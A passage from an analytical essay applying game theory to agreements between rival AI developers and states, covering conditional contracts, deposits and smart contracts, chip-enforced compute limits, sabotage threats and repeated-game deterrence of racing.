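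Now suppose they can sign a contract that takes effect only if all three sign. If A and B sign, C gets 3 by signing and 0 by refusing. If A or B refuses, the contract never takes effect, so signing doesn't change C's payoff. The same is true for A and B, so none of them can lose by signing.

A contract that needs only two signatures works less well. Once A and B have signed, C gets 4 by staying out and 3 by joining, so it stays out, leaving A and B with 1 each. Every developer would like to be the one that stays out, so all three may wait for the others to sign.

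Requiring all three signatures gives each developer a veto. If C will never sign because it sincerely believes that AI is safe, A and B get 0 each when they could have had 1. They could add a clause that lets them go ahead without C after a deadline. But if C is only pretending to be unwilling, it gets 4 by refusing. A and B therefore have to judge whether C's refusal is sincere before they write the clause.

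Even a contract signed by all three needs a reliable check and an expected penalty, such as a lost deposit, that is greater than the gain of 1 that each could get by racing in secret.

### Conditions that are circular or vague

Some conditional promises contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Developers would have a similar problem if each promised to use 10 percent less computing power than the other, because the only amount that satisfies both promises is zero.

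Other promises are consistent but never take effect. If each developer says that it will pause once the other has paused, both can keep racing forever without breaking their word. The solution in the commitment folk theorem is to make each promise depend on the other side's promise rather than its conduct. Both developers could sign a text stating that they will pause on 1 March if the other has signed the same text by then. Neither has to move first, and once both have signed, the text requires both to pause. Companies need to take the same care with clauses in their safety policies that depend on what competitors do.

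Vague triggers are dangerous because a party may gain from how it interprets them. Suppose a developer promises to hold back unless its rival "comes close" to a dangerous capability. If the rival is keeping its side of the bargain, the developer can gain 0.7 in Gan's table by deciding that the rival has come close. The promise therefore has to specify a measurement, a deadline and someone other than the beneficiary to make the decision. In the shop example, Kalai and colleagues give this job to the newspaper, which should reject any advertisement that does not produce a definite price. Precision also has a drawback, since an exact limit on computing encourages developers to train just below it.

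### Racing to commit first

Commitments can also lead to disaster when each party hurries to bind itself before the other does. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If one keeps going while the other swerves, the first gets 10 and the second gets −20. If neither swerves, both get −100. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

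Two developers negotiating a joint limit could get into the same trouble. Each might adopt an irrevocable rule that it will race unless it gets 60 percent of the permitted computing power. If each adopts its rule before learning of the other's, they race even though each would have preferred 40 percent to no deal.

A proposal called Boomerang tries to prevent this with a compulsory delay. Everyone registers commitments with one shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which works by these rules:

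- A new commitment stays tentative for a fixed period and then becomes final.
- During that period, its owner decides whether to keep or cancel it and submits a hash of the decision. The owner reveals the decision only after the period has ended.
- Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so its owner has no safe way to reveal it and put pressure on the other side.
- A later commitment may depend on an earlier one, but normally not the other way round.

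Suppose the delay is one minute. At one second past the hour, Alice commits to driving straight. Bob does the same a second later, before seeing her commitment. Once both know that Alice was first, Bob submits a sealed decision to cancel his commitment if Alice keeps hers, and Alice submits a sealed decision to keep hers. When they open the decisions, Bob's commitment is cancelled and he swerves. He gets −20 and she gets 10, instead of −100 each.

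Under an extra rule, Alice's earlier commitment may depend on Bob's later one if he permits it. Bob can make a new commitment to stop his car, concede publicly that Alice is the braver driver and pay her 1, on condition that she cancels her earlier one. Alice gets 11 and Bob gets −1, so both gain from the delay.

Boomerang moves the race to the start of the process, where the first party to register still has the advantage. It also works only if parties find it hard to commit anywhere else. A government that wants to win a standoff could pass a law or stake its reputation on a public promise, and a party that is ahead has good reason to prefer an irrevocable commitment to a tentative one. The others could penalise commitments made outside the system, but punishing is a burden that each would rather leave to someone else.

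A party could also get around the secrecy rule by announcing its decision and hiring a trusted intermediary to submit the hash with a random number that the intermediary tells nobody. Others would believe the announcement but could not prove it in time to cancel the commitment. A party that expects further disputes might refuse to give way even when it came second, to frighten its opponents next time. For a handful of governments, it may be enough to use a simpler version in which every proposal stays non-binding until a common signing date. They would do best to agree on this before any of them has a clear lead, because a leader will not want to give up the power to commit first.

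### Promises triggered by evidence of danger

Developers that disagree about how dangerous AI is may still be able to agree on what would count as evidence of danger. A sceptical developer expects to give up little by promising to pause if a specified danger appears, because it doubts it will ever have to keep the promise, while a worried developer values the promise because it expects the evidence to arrive. In the RAND example, evidence that raised a country's estimate of the shared harm from 1 to more than 2 could persuade it not to accelerate. But the evidence may come from a rival that would benefit if the country slowed down.

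*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Racing makes warnings look manipulative, because a laboratory can gain by exaggerating a risk to persuade its rival to slow down.

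A developer might heavily discount a rival's warning of danger. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a grave danger. It expects its rival to report a real danger every time, and to give a false warning half the time when there is none. After a warning, the chance that the danger is real is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18 percent. If the developer can check the evidence well enough to cut the rate of false warnings from 50 percent to 5 percent, that chance rises to 69 percent.

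In the ICML model, laboratories can fall into a hysteresis trap, in which they keep behaving as before even after conditions have changed. For fear of losing its position, each laboratory sets too high a threshold of risk for acting, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. A laboratory can also destroy trust in shared evidence by disclosing evidence selectively to make a danger look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it for itself. A developer far ahead of the others may therefore struggle to convince them of a danger it discovers first, because nobody else may be able to reproduce its findings.

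A warning can also backfire when the rival believes it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a dangerous capability. The evidence helps defenders, for instance by letting them patch vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so the warning is also a sign that the laboratory is ahead, and its rival may work faster to catch up.

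These figures follow from Ding's equations with invented inputs. The rival is willing to speed up if it thinks the sender is at least 50 percent likely to be advanced. Advanced laboratories produce 70 percent of dangerous findings. A rival's acceleration reduces an advanced laboratory's payoff by 4 and a less advanced one's by 2. The cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The reward for issuing a warning includes the benefit of averting an accident and any outside subsidy.

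| | Reward of 2.2 | Reward of 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that an advanced laboratory reports | 6% | 12% |
| Findings that a less advanced laboratory reports | 14% | 28% |
| Warnings that make the rival speed up | 40% | 80% |

Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have more to lose. The rival speeds up after only some warnings, because if it always did, too few advanced laboratories would report to make speeding up worthwhile. Doubling the reward doubles both the number of warnings and the share that lead the rival to speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. Someone who counted only published warnings would see the increase in reporting but miss the increase in acceleration.

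Ding shows that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, despite the extra racing they cause, if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to avert an accident that would also harm it. A subsidy can remove that guarantee by paying laboratories to issue warnings they would otherwise have judged not worth the competitive disadvantage. Adding a confidential channel to a smaller audience can make each public warning much less likely to provoke a rival.

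The real-world evidence is thinner. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and OpenAI soon expanded its programme giving cybersecurity defenders access to its models. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether one caused the other. A clearer example of a rival reacting to signs of progress does not involve safety. OpenAI reported that it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough.

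An actual accident might not stop a race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a limited disaster would not by itself remove the pressure to deploy first in a winner-takes-all race, and could increase it. In its model, a disaster helps only if it leads to new rules that change the payoffs, such as liability for harm or a requirement to share extreme profits.

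A binding promise to pause can stop a rival from accelerating after a warning, but it gives each side a new reason to mislead. A developer that is behind gains from exaggerating evidence to trigger a pause, while the leader gains from hiding a danger that would stop its work. Inspectors could reduce both incentives by running the same tests on every party's models on a fixed schedule. But compulsory testing without a binding pause could make matters worse. With the inputs used above, a rival that learned of every dangerous finding would see a 70 percent chance that the sender was advanced and would speed up every time. The agreement therefore has to make the same test result trigger a pause for all parties at once.

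## Deposits, penalties and hardware limits

A conditional promise can be enforced with a deposit the developer makes in advance, a penalty imposed by the other parties, or a chip that blocks the forbidden job.

### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose each party hands over a deposit *D* and forfeits it if inspectors catch it cheating. Suppose also that detection changes nothing else, so the cheater keeps whatever it gained by racing. If *g* is the gain from cheating and *q* the probability of detection, cheating pays *g* − *qD* more than compliance. The deposit therefore deters cheating when

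*D* ≥ *g*/*q*

In Gan's table, racing alone has a payoff of 3.2 and joint restraint has a payoff of 2.5, so the gain from cheating, *g*, is 0.7. If inspectors detect one violation in five, the deposit must be at least 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Each developer would therefore have to stake more than the 2.5 it hopes to get from the agreement. At the same detection rate, a developer that could gain $20 billion by cheating would have to deposit at least $100 billion.

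A smaller deposit is enough if the other party discovers the violation in time to resume racing. The cheater already loses 2.2 when racing resumes, so the deposit only has to make up the difference, 0.7/*q* − 2.2.

| Chance of detection | Deposit if detection changes nothing else | Deposit if the rival resumes racing in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.1 |
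| 50% | 1.4 | None |

False alarms raise the deposit needed to deter cheating. If an honest developer loses its deposit with probability *f*, the formula becomes *D* ≥ *g*/(*q* − *f*), because honesty reduces the chance of losing the deposit by only *q* − *f*. With OVIG's average error rate and 300 checks, *f* would be 15 percent if a single failed check forfeited the deposit. If a cheater lost it 20 percent of the time, the deposit would have to be 14. An honest developer would then expect to lose 2.1, more than the 1.5 it gains from joint restraint over a joint race, so it would do better not to sign.

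The formula also assumes that losing the deposit would deter a developer from cheating, but a government could quietly repay its national champion, and a developer that expected to dominate the world economy might accept losing any sum. The parties also have to decide what happens to a forfeited deposit. Giving it to the rival would give the rival a reason to make false accusations, so it is safer to destroy the money or give it to someone with no stake in the race.

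### Escrow and smart contracts

In an ordinary escrow, a third party holds the money. The developers agree on the limit, what evidence counts as a breach, and who will judge it. Each pays its deposit before the limit takes effect. At the end of the term, the escrow agent returns the deposits unless the judge has reported a breach. But the government of the place where the agent keeps the deposits can freeze or seize them. American and Chinese developers may not find a bank that both trust with $100 billion.

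A smart contract replaces the agent with a program on a blockchain. For two developers it could work as follows:

1. The developers publish the code, and each has its own engineers check it.
2. Each sends its deposit to the contract. If both deposits have not arrived by a deadline, the code refunds whatever has.
3. The code lists the public keys of five inspectors and accepts a report of a breach only if three of them sign it.
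4. After a valid report, the accused has 30 days to appeal to a second panel, whose keys are also in the code.
5. If the appeal fails, the code destroys the deposit. If no report arrives before the term ends, it refunds both developers.

The weak point is the inspectors' report. Programmers call a contract's source of outside facts an oracle, and the contract is only as reliable as its oracle. A cheater that stands to lose $100 billion could offer three inspectors $1 billion each to stay silent, or a rival could bribe three to accuse an honest developer. Stolen or forged keys would work as well as bribes, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 also matter here if they affect the signatures the contract accepts.

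The contract can confirm some breaches without an oracle. If a developer signs two conflicting tree heads, anyone can submit both, and the code can check that they conflict. The code can also penalise a developer that fails to open a hash commitment by a deadline. It cannot confirm a hidden training run this way, because the run leaves no such evidence.

### The DAO theft

Mistakes in the code are a further risk. The thieves who robbed the DAO in 2016 exploited its withdrawal code, which sent the money first and reduced the member's balance afterwards. Suppose the fund held 1,000 coins and an attacker was entitled to 10. The attacker would collect them with a program that requested another withdrawal as soon as the coins arrived. The balance would still be 10, so the fund, following its code as written, would pay again, and the loop could continue for as long as the attacker kept it running.

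The fund's rules kept the attacker from moving the coins for about four weeks. That gave the people running Ethereum time to agree on the rescue, a hard fork, which is a change to the shared software that not everyone has to accept. A minority kept the old ledger, where the theft was never reversed. A deposit on a blockchain is therefore safe from reversal only while most of the people who maintain the chain want it to be. A government that had just forfeited $100 billion would have a strong reason to press them to reverse the loss.

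Mathematical proof can show that code meets its specification, and might have caught the DAO's mistake, but it cannot show that the specification is a good one. The currency TerraUSD was meant to stay at one dollar because holders could always exchange it for a dollar's worth of a sister coin, Luna. Its code worked as intended, but when holders lost confidence in 2022, the two coins lost about $45 billion of market value in under a week. Developers who had put their deposits in TerraUSD would have had almost nothing left to forfeit.

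### Penalising only those who pledged

Only developers that agree to pay a deposit can lose it, so the most reckless can stay out. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) argue in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that the freedom to stay out can be an advantage when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is.

In the model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. A safe developer bears a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed *s*, but with some probability a disaster destroys everything it has earned. The table below gives approximate payoffs for the main example, where *s* is 1.5, and leaves out the small costs and earnings from each round. Payoffs are scaled so that the prize is worth 1 per round to a developer that wins alone at the safe speed. A safe developer that races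 an unsafe one gets almost nothing.

| Chance of disaster | Each of two safe developers | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Each of two unsafe developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The model has a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever does best. Its behaviour depends on the chance of disaster:

- Below 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 percent, unsafe development spreads, and the developers are better off for it.
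- Between 33 percent and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent, unsafe development still spreads, although all would do better if all were safe.
- Above 78 percent, safe development spreads without any help.

Only the middle range of risk needs a penalty, but a regulator may not know which range applies. Han and colleagues compare two policies, one of which lets a developer slow down any unsafe rival by also slowing itself. If punishing slows the punisher only a little, safe development takes over even in much of the low-risk range, where it counts as a loss in the model. If punishing slows the punisher a lot, unsafe development remains common in much of the middle range.

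Under the other policy, two developers can first pledge to be safe, and only a developer that breaks its pledge can be punished. Some developers refuse to pledge and take risks openly, while others pledge and then cheat. The most important type keeps its pledge and punishes a partner that cheats, but takes risks itself if the partner won't pledge.

When the chance of disaster is 20 percent, open risk-takers earn 0.6 from each other while pledge-keepers earn 0.5, so risk-taking spreads and nobody punishes it. At 50 percent, pledge-keepers still earn 0.5, but an open risk-taker earns only 0.375 from anyone who responds to its refusal to pledge by racing, so pledging spreads. The same policy suits both cases without anyone having to estimate the risk. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the penalty.

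In the model, a disaster costs the reckless developer its own earnings and harms nobody else. Han and colleagues can therefore treat unsafe development at a 20 percent risk as desirable. If the disaster also hurt rivals and the public, the freedom to stay out would look much worse. The model also covers only pairs of developers and leaves out hidden cheating. Han and colleagues expect similar results for larger groups. The standard penalty in the model cuts a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. They suggest penalizing cheaters by damaging their reputations, but it is hard to see how that alone would slow a frontier developer by two-thirds.

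### Rules built into chips

A chip that blocks forbidden training runs would make detection and punishment less important. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a design, abbreviated flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small second chip, the guarantee processor, and all data and instructions going in or out would pass through this processor. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, they would erase the secret keys inside and could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

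The guarantee processor would issue signed receipts recording details of its chip's work, such as the number of operations in a job and the hashes of the data. Receipts from thousands of chips could be added up to show that a model used less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. Receipts covering the chips' whole capacity, including idle time, would also be useful for compute accounting.

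A chip could prove its rough location by answering a signal from a trusted computer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the computer receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

The same processor could enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues give these examples:

- It blocks any operation that would take a training run over a computing limit.
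- It stops training if the developer skips a required test, or if the model scores above a danger threshold.
- It refuses to send a powerful model to a chip without the same protections.
- It requires a current licence for large jobs.

The licence has to expire because an owner could block an order to stop from reaching its chips, but could not forge the authority's signature on a renewal. The processor therefore needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock among the requirements, along with a secure source of random numbers and, ideally, signatures that withstand quantum computers.

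*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how states could change the rules that a chip enforces. A few major states or blocs act as approvers, and the chip accepts new rules only if all of them have signed. Each version expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and the chip then locks unless it has received another. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones, so no single state can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. But if an extension needs too few signatures, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the looser ones for its own data centres.

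Developers could also bind their own chips without any common authority. A developer would choose a set of rules and a period during which even it could not cancel them. Its rivals could check that the commitment was in place. The parties could take turns, so that none had to bind all its chips first. A developer with 100,000 chips could bind 10,000, wait for its rival to do the same, and then bind more. If each also promised to renew a month before its commitment ran out, the others would have a month's warning if one meant to leave.

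The processor can monitor only the computation, so it cannot detect whether a user searching for flaws in a computer system means to repair or exploit them. A developer could also train several smaller models, each under the limit, and combine them into one system, although Petrie and colleagues expect this to work less well than a single large model. The rules also have no effect on chips made without the device.

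Rival states would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own guarantee processor. Every enclosure would contain both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. They would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one sabotaged device if there were 1,000, but only a 1 percent chance if there were ten, and a state might need only one to steal a model.

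### When hardware limits are more stable than verification

A limit that nobody can break sounds more stable than one that somebody merely checks. Aarne and Petrie argue that the opposite is usually true, using a model of two rival states. They set the value of the agreement at 1 and the value of winning a race at *V*. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. If it does not, the state that defects first wins with probability *w*. Losing is worth 0, the same as catastrophe. Neither state gains by defecting if

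*V*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1

If *V* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. If *V* is 2, meaning that winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to 56 percent, and the risk of catastrophe has to rise to about a third to raise it to 75 percent. In the model, defeat is also as bad as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI, which makes racing more tempting than it is in their model.

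The choice of mechanism depends on *w*, the cheater's chance of winning. With verification alone, neither state's chips are restricted, so a state that discovers cheating can respond at once and the cheater's chance of winning stays close to 50 percent. With rules in the hardware, a state that finds a way around them can use its chips without limits while its rival's chips are still restricted. If the cheater is also an approver, it can refuse to sign any change that would lift those restrictions. Suppose its chance of winning is 55 percent under verification and 80 percent under hardware rules. With *V* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 percent, defection is worth 0.74 under verification and 1.08 under hardware rules, so only the verified agreement is stable.

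Hardware limits have the advantage if even a short breach could cause a catastrophe or give the cheater a decisive lead, because the response would come too late. Aarne and Petrie think this danger is currently implausible, since with almost immediate detection the decisive step would have to take only hours. Hardware limits also prevent a sudden collapse in which both sides switch all their chips to forbidden work on the same day.

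Detection that fast is realistic only for chips that carry the device. A hidden cluster of ordinary chips could run for months before anyone found it. Hardware rules would hold back only the honest side, so they make it more important to search for undeclared compute.

### Chip-security law and products in late 2026

Congress is moving towards a law on tracking where chips are. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the Chip Security Act cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March. By 8 December the act was part of the annual defence bill, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days.

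The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Either a location signal or periodic audits would qualify. Rehman (2026), writing as a non-expert in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner could move its chips around if it knew when the auditors were coming. The objection seems right, and the department could address it by requiring inspections at random times.

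The Act would do much less than a flexHEG. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, quotes wording that the bill does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Act would help to show where a chip is but would not limit what the chip computes. It covers chips abroad but not American developers' domestic data centres, so it is an export control rather than a mutual commitment.

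The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could track its chips, but they put nothing in writing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the tracking feature.

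Nvidia announced expanded export-control programmes on 30 November (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). The closest commercial technology to a guarantee processor is confidential computing, which runs work inside chip enclaves. Petrie and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the versions for AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, which rules out frontier training.

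### Sabotage as a penalty from outside

All these devices need the cooperation of the developer they restrain, or at least of its chip supplier, but a threat of sabotage does not. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals could start by spying and using covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, then attack power supplies or eventually bomb data centres.

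The threat of sabotage works only if the state making it would rather attack than race. Suppose, in Gan's terms, that successful sabotage restores joint restraint, worth 2.5, and that a failed attempt starts a war worth 0. Resuming the race is worth 1.0, so sabotage is better only if its chance of success is above 40 percent. A developer can reduce that chance by spreading its work over many sites, protecting them better and keeping copies of its models elsewhere.

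Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes its project, so it depends on intelligence about the rival's progress. Suppose 5 percent of states are cheating, and intelligence agencies flag 80 percent of the cheaters and 10 percent of the honest states. About 70 percent of the flagged states would then be honest, so attacking on this evidence would punish honest states more often than cheaters. A state that expected to be attacked even if it complied would have less reason to comply.

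Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. A destroyed data centre takes many months to replace, but stolen or surviving model weights and research ideas are still usable, and a spoiled training run can restart from a saved checkpoint. The attack could also lead to retaliation between nuclear powers. Defenders of MAIM can reply that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone names it, and that clear warnings and agreed red lines would make it less dangerous. That is a good argument for inspections, which could show an anxious rival that there is nothing it needs to attack.

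Aarne and Petrie describe a gentler form of the same threat. Each bloc could hold the power to withhold operating licences from much of the other's AI hardware. A state that was falling behind could use this veto to bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology. Unlike bomb damage, the veto could be reversed once the two sides agreed. But the leading state would have to accept the other's veto while it was still ahead.

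### Who can revoke them

A penalty or hardware limit is binding only if a developer that wants to cheat cannot lift it. Much therefore depends on who else can.

| Device | Who can lift it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit with an escrow agent | The agent, or a government with power over it | Return or seize the money |
| Deposit in a smart contract | Most of those who run the blockchain | Change the shared ledger |
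| Punishment by another pledger | The party entitled to punish | Decide not to |
| Developer's own fixed-term rules in chips | Nobody until the term ends | None, short of breaking the device |
| Shared rules in chips | All the approving states together | Sign a new version |
| Operating licence | The authority that issues it | Grant a licence |
| Location checks under American law | The United States government | Change the law or its rules |
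| Threat of sabotage | The state making the threat | Back down |

The developer's own fixed-term rules are the hardest to escape and also the hardest to correct. If engineers find after a week that a rule blocks a safety test, the developer has to wait for the term to end. A three-month term limits the damage from such a mistake to three months, but the other parties can count on the promise for only that long unless the developer renews it.

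## Cooperation sustained by the threat of renewed racing

Two developers can also keep an agreement without deposits, special chips or an outside enforcer, as long as each expects to keep dealing with the other. If one cheats, the other can go back to racing, and this threat deters a developer that still cares about what happens after its rival finds out.

### How much the future has to matter

Suppose the two developers in Gan's table face the same choice every month and receive a payoff each time. A developer gets *T* = 3.2 by racing alone, while each gets *C* = 2.5 from joint restraint and *R* = 1.0 from a joint race. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a developer values next month's payoff relative to this month's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives next month and 0.81 if it arrives the month after.

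Under a rule called grim trigger, both developers hold back until either one races, and then both race forever. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* notes that the rule also applies to the cheater, which keeps racing after its own violation. The wronged developer's best response is then to race as well, as it threatened.

A developer that follows the rule gets *C* every month, worth *C*/(1 − δ) in total. A cheater gets *T* this month and *R* in every later month, worth *T* + δ*R*/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

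δ ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32

This is the same as the 32 percent chance of timely detection that deterred cheating in a single round. A potential cheater discounts the drop from 3.2 to 1.0 in both cases, in the single round because it might not happen and here because it comes later.

Most companies and governments value a payoff next month at far more than a third of the same payoff this month. But the discount factor δ also has to account for the chance that the agreement ends for some unrelated reason, such as a bankruptcy, a change of government or an outsider overtaking both parties. If that chance is 10 percent a month, δ cannot exceed 0.9, however patient the developers are.

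A known end date makes cooperation much harder to sustain. In the last month, neither developer has any future cooperation to lose, so both race. Because both will race in the last month anyway, they have nothing to lose by racing in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. An agreement that ends when a safety test is passed, on a date nobody can predict, avoids this problem.

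### Late or uncertain detection

Now suppose the other developer needs *L* months to discover the cheating. The cheater gets *T* for *L* months and *R* from then on, and the condition becomes

δ^*L* ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*)

| Months until discovery | Lowest monthly discount factor that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.91 |
| 24 | 0.95 |

For cooperation to hold, a payoff that arrives after cheating is discovered must be worth at least 32 percent of the same payoff today, however long discovery takes. A government that discounts the future by 10 percent a year and expects the rivalry to go on indefinitely would meet this condition even if discovery took ten years. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that the agreement ends anyway, discovery can take at most ten months.

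Discovery may also be a matter of luck. Suppose inspectors discover each month of cheating with probability *p*. The cheater gains *T* − *C* now. If inspectors catch it, it loses *C* − *R* in every later month, which is worth δ(*C* − *R*)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating does not pay if

*p* ≥ (1 − δ)(*T* − *C*)/[δ(*C* − *R*)]

The required chance of detection is 5.2 percent a month at δ = 0.9 and 2.5 percent at δ = 0.95. Inspection can be much weaker than in a single round because a cheater loses 1.5 every month instead of once. The satellite images in the earlier example, with a 10 percent chance of detection, were too weak to support a one-off deal but would be enough here.

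### Why a breakout defeats the threat

These three conditions assume that the cheater suffers when its rival returns to racing. That assumption fails if the cheater achieves a breakout, a secret advance that gives it a decisive lead. Suppose a breakout takes six months and the cheater then keeps receiving 3.2 a month forever. If the cheating goes undiscovered for longer than that, the cheater receives 3.2 every month, compared with 2.5 for honesty, so cheating is better at any discount factor. Patience makes cheating more attractive, since a patient developer puts more value on a permanent lead.

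Chance detection fails in a similar way. At δ = 0.9, a 5.2 percent monthly chance of discovery was just enough to deter cheating in the endless game. But when a breakout takes six months, a cheater has a 73 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, and cheating is worth an average of 2.77 a month after discounting. To deter it, inspectors would need about a 9 percent chance of discovering it each month, or about 21 percent if a breakout took only two months. Gan argues that the time left for a response may also shrink while a pause lasts.

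So the length of a breakout matters much more than ordinary impatience. Two governments could agree on every payoff in the table and still disagree about whether the threat of renewed racing protects them, if one thinks a six-month lead can be closed and the other does not.

### False alarms

Permanent racing is a harsh response to a mistake. Cartels face the same problem, and *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1982) studies how they police themselves. When the price falls, a firm cannot tell whether customers are buying less or another member is secretly selling more. If members never reacted, they could cheat safely. They therefore start a price war when the price falls far enough, even though sometimes nobody has cheated, and later return to the agreement.

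AI developers could do the same. Suppose δ is 0.95, and inspectors raise an alarm in 20 percent of months when a party is cheating and in 2 percent when both are honest. Under grim trigger, two honest developers would race forever after the first false alarm, which comes after 50 months on average. Their average payoff would be 2.09 a month. If they instead raced for four months after each alarm and then held back again, they would still gain nothing by cheating, and honest developers would average 2.40 a month.

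Four months of racing would leave both developers with more capable models, whereas a price war leaves little behind. They could agree to stop racing, but they could hardly unlearn what they had found. It is therefore worth investigating an alarm before responding, as Cankaya proposes for mismatches in training records. But a cheater can use the time an investigation takes. Three months of enquiries would lengthen a six-month lag in responding to nine months and raise the required discount factor from 0.83 to 0.88.

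### Talking the other side out of it

After a violation, grim trigger leaves each developer with 1.0 a month instead of the 2.5 it could have. Both would gain by forgiving the violation and resuming cooperation. But if a developer expects to be forgiven, the threat doesn't deter it from violating.

Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that cooperation can survive this problem. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, extended the result to other repeated games in which a punishment may not harm both players. In Gan's table, the cheater could hold back for one month while the wronged developer races. The cheater gets 0.6 and the wronged developer gets 3.2, so the wronged developer has no reason to waive the punishment. The cheater accepts it because refusing would restart it. Cheating gains 0.7 in one month and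 loses 1.9 in the next, which deters any developer with a discount factor above 0.7/1.9, or about 0.37.

For AI, this penance would permit a month of dangerous development. It would also encourage false accusations, as a forfeited deposit paid to the rival does. Cutting the amount of computing the cheater is permitted would be better, because only the cheater would lose and nobody would have to race. The other developer would gain little, so it would have less reason to invent a violation.

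### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In a repeated game every month looks like the last, but AI capabilities accumulate and a catastrophe could end the game for everyone. Fudenberg and Koh built both features into *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, their model of September 2026. It works as follows:

- Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds.
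- A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. It represents the capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle.
- There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any time, at a rate called the hazard, which rises or stays level as the gap widens. A model already above the threshold remains dangerous during a pause.
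- A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose both firms start level at the threshold. If they pace, they advance together at speed *g* and run no risk. Their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β), and each unit of current profit is worth 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)] in total. If they race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but disaster may strike. With a constant hazard λ, each unit is worth 1/[*r* + λ − (α − β)]. Pacing is worth more if

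λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β)

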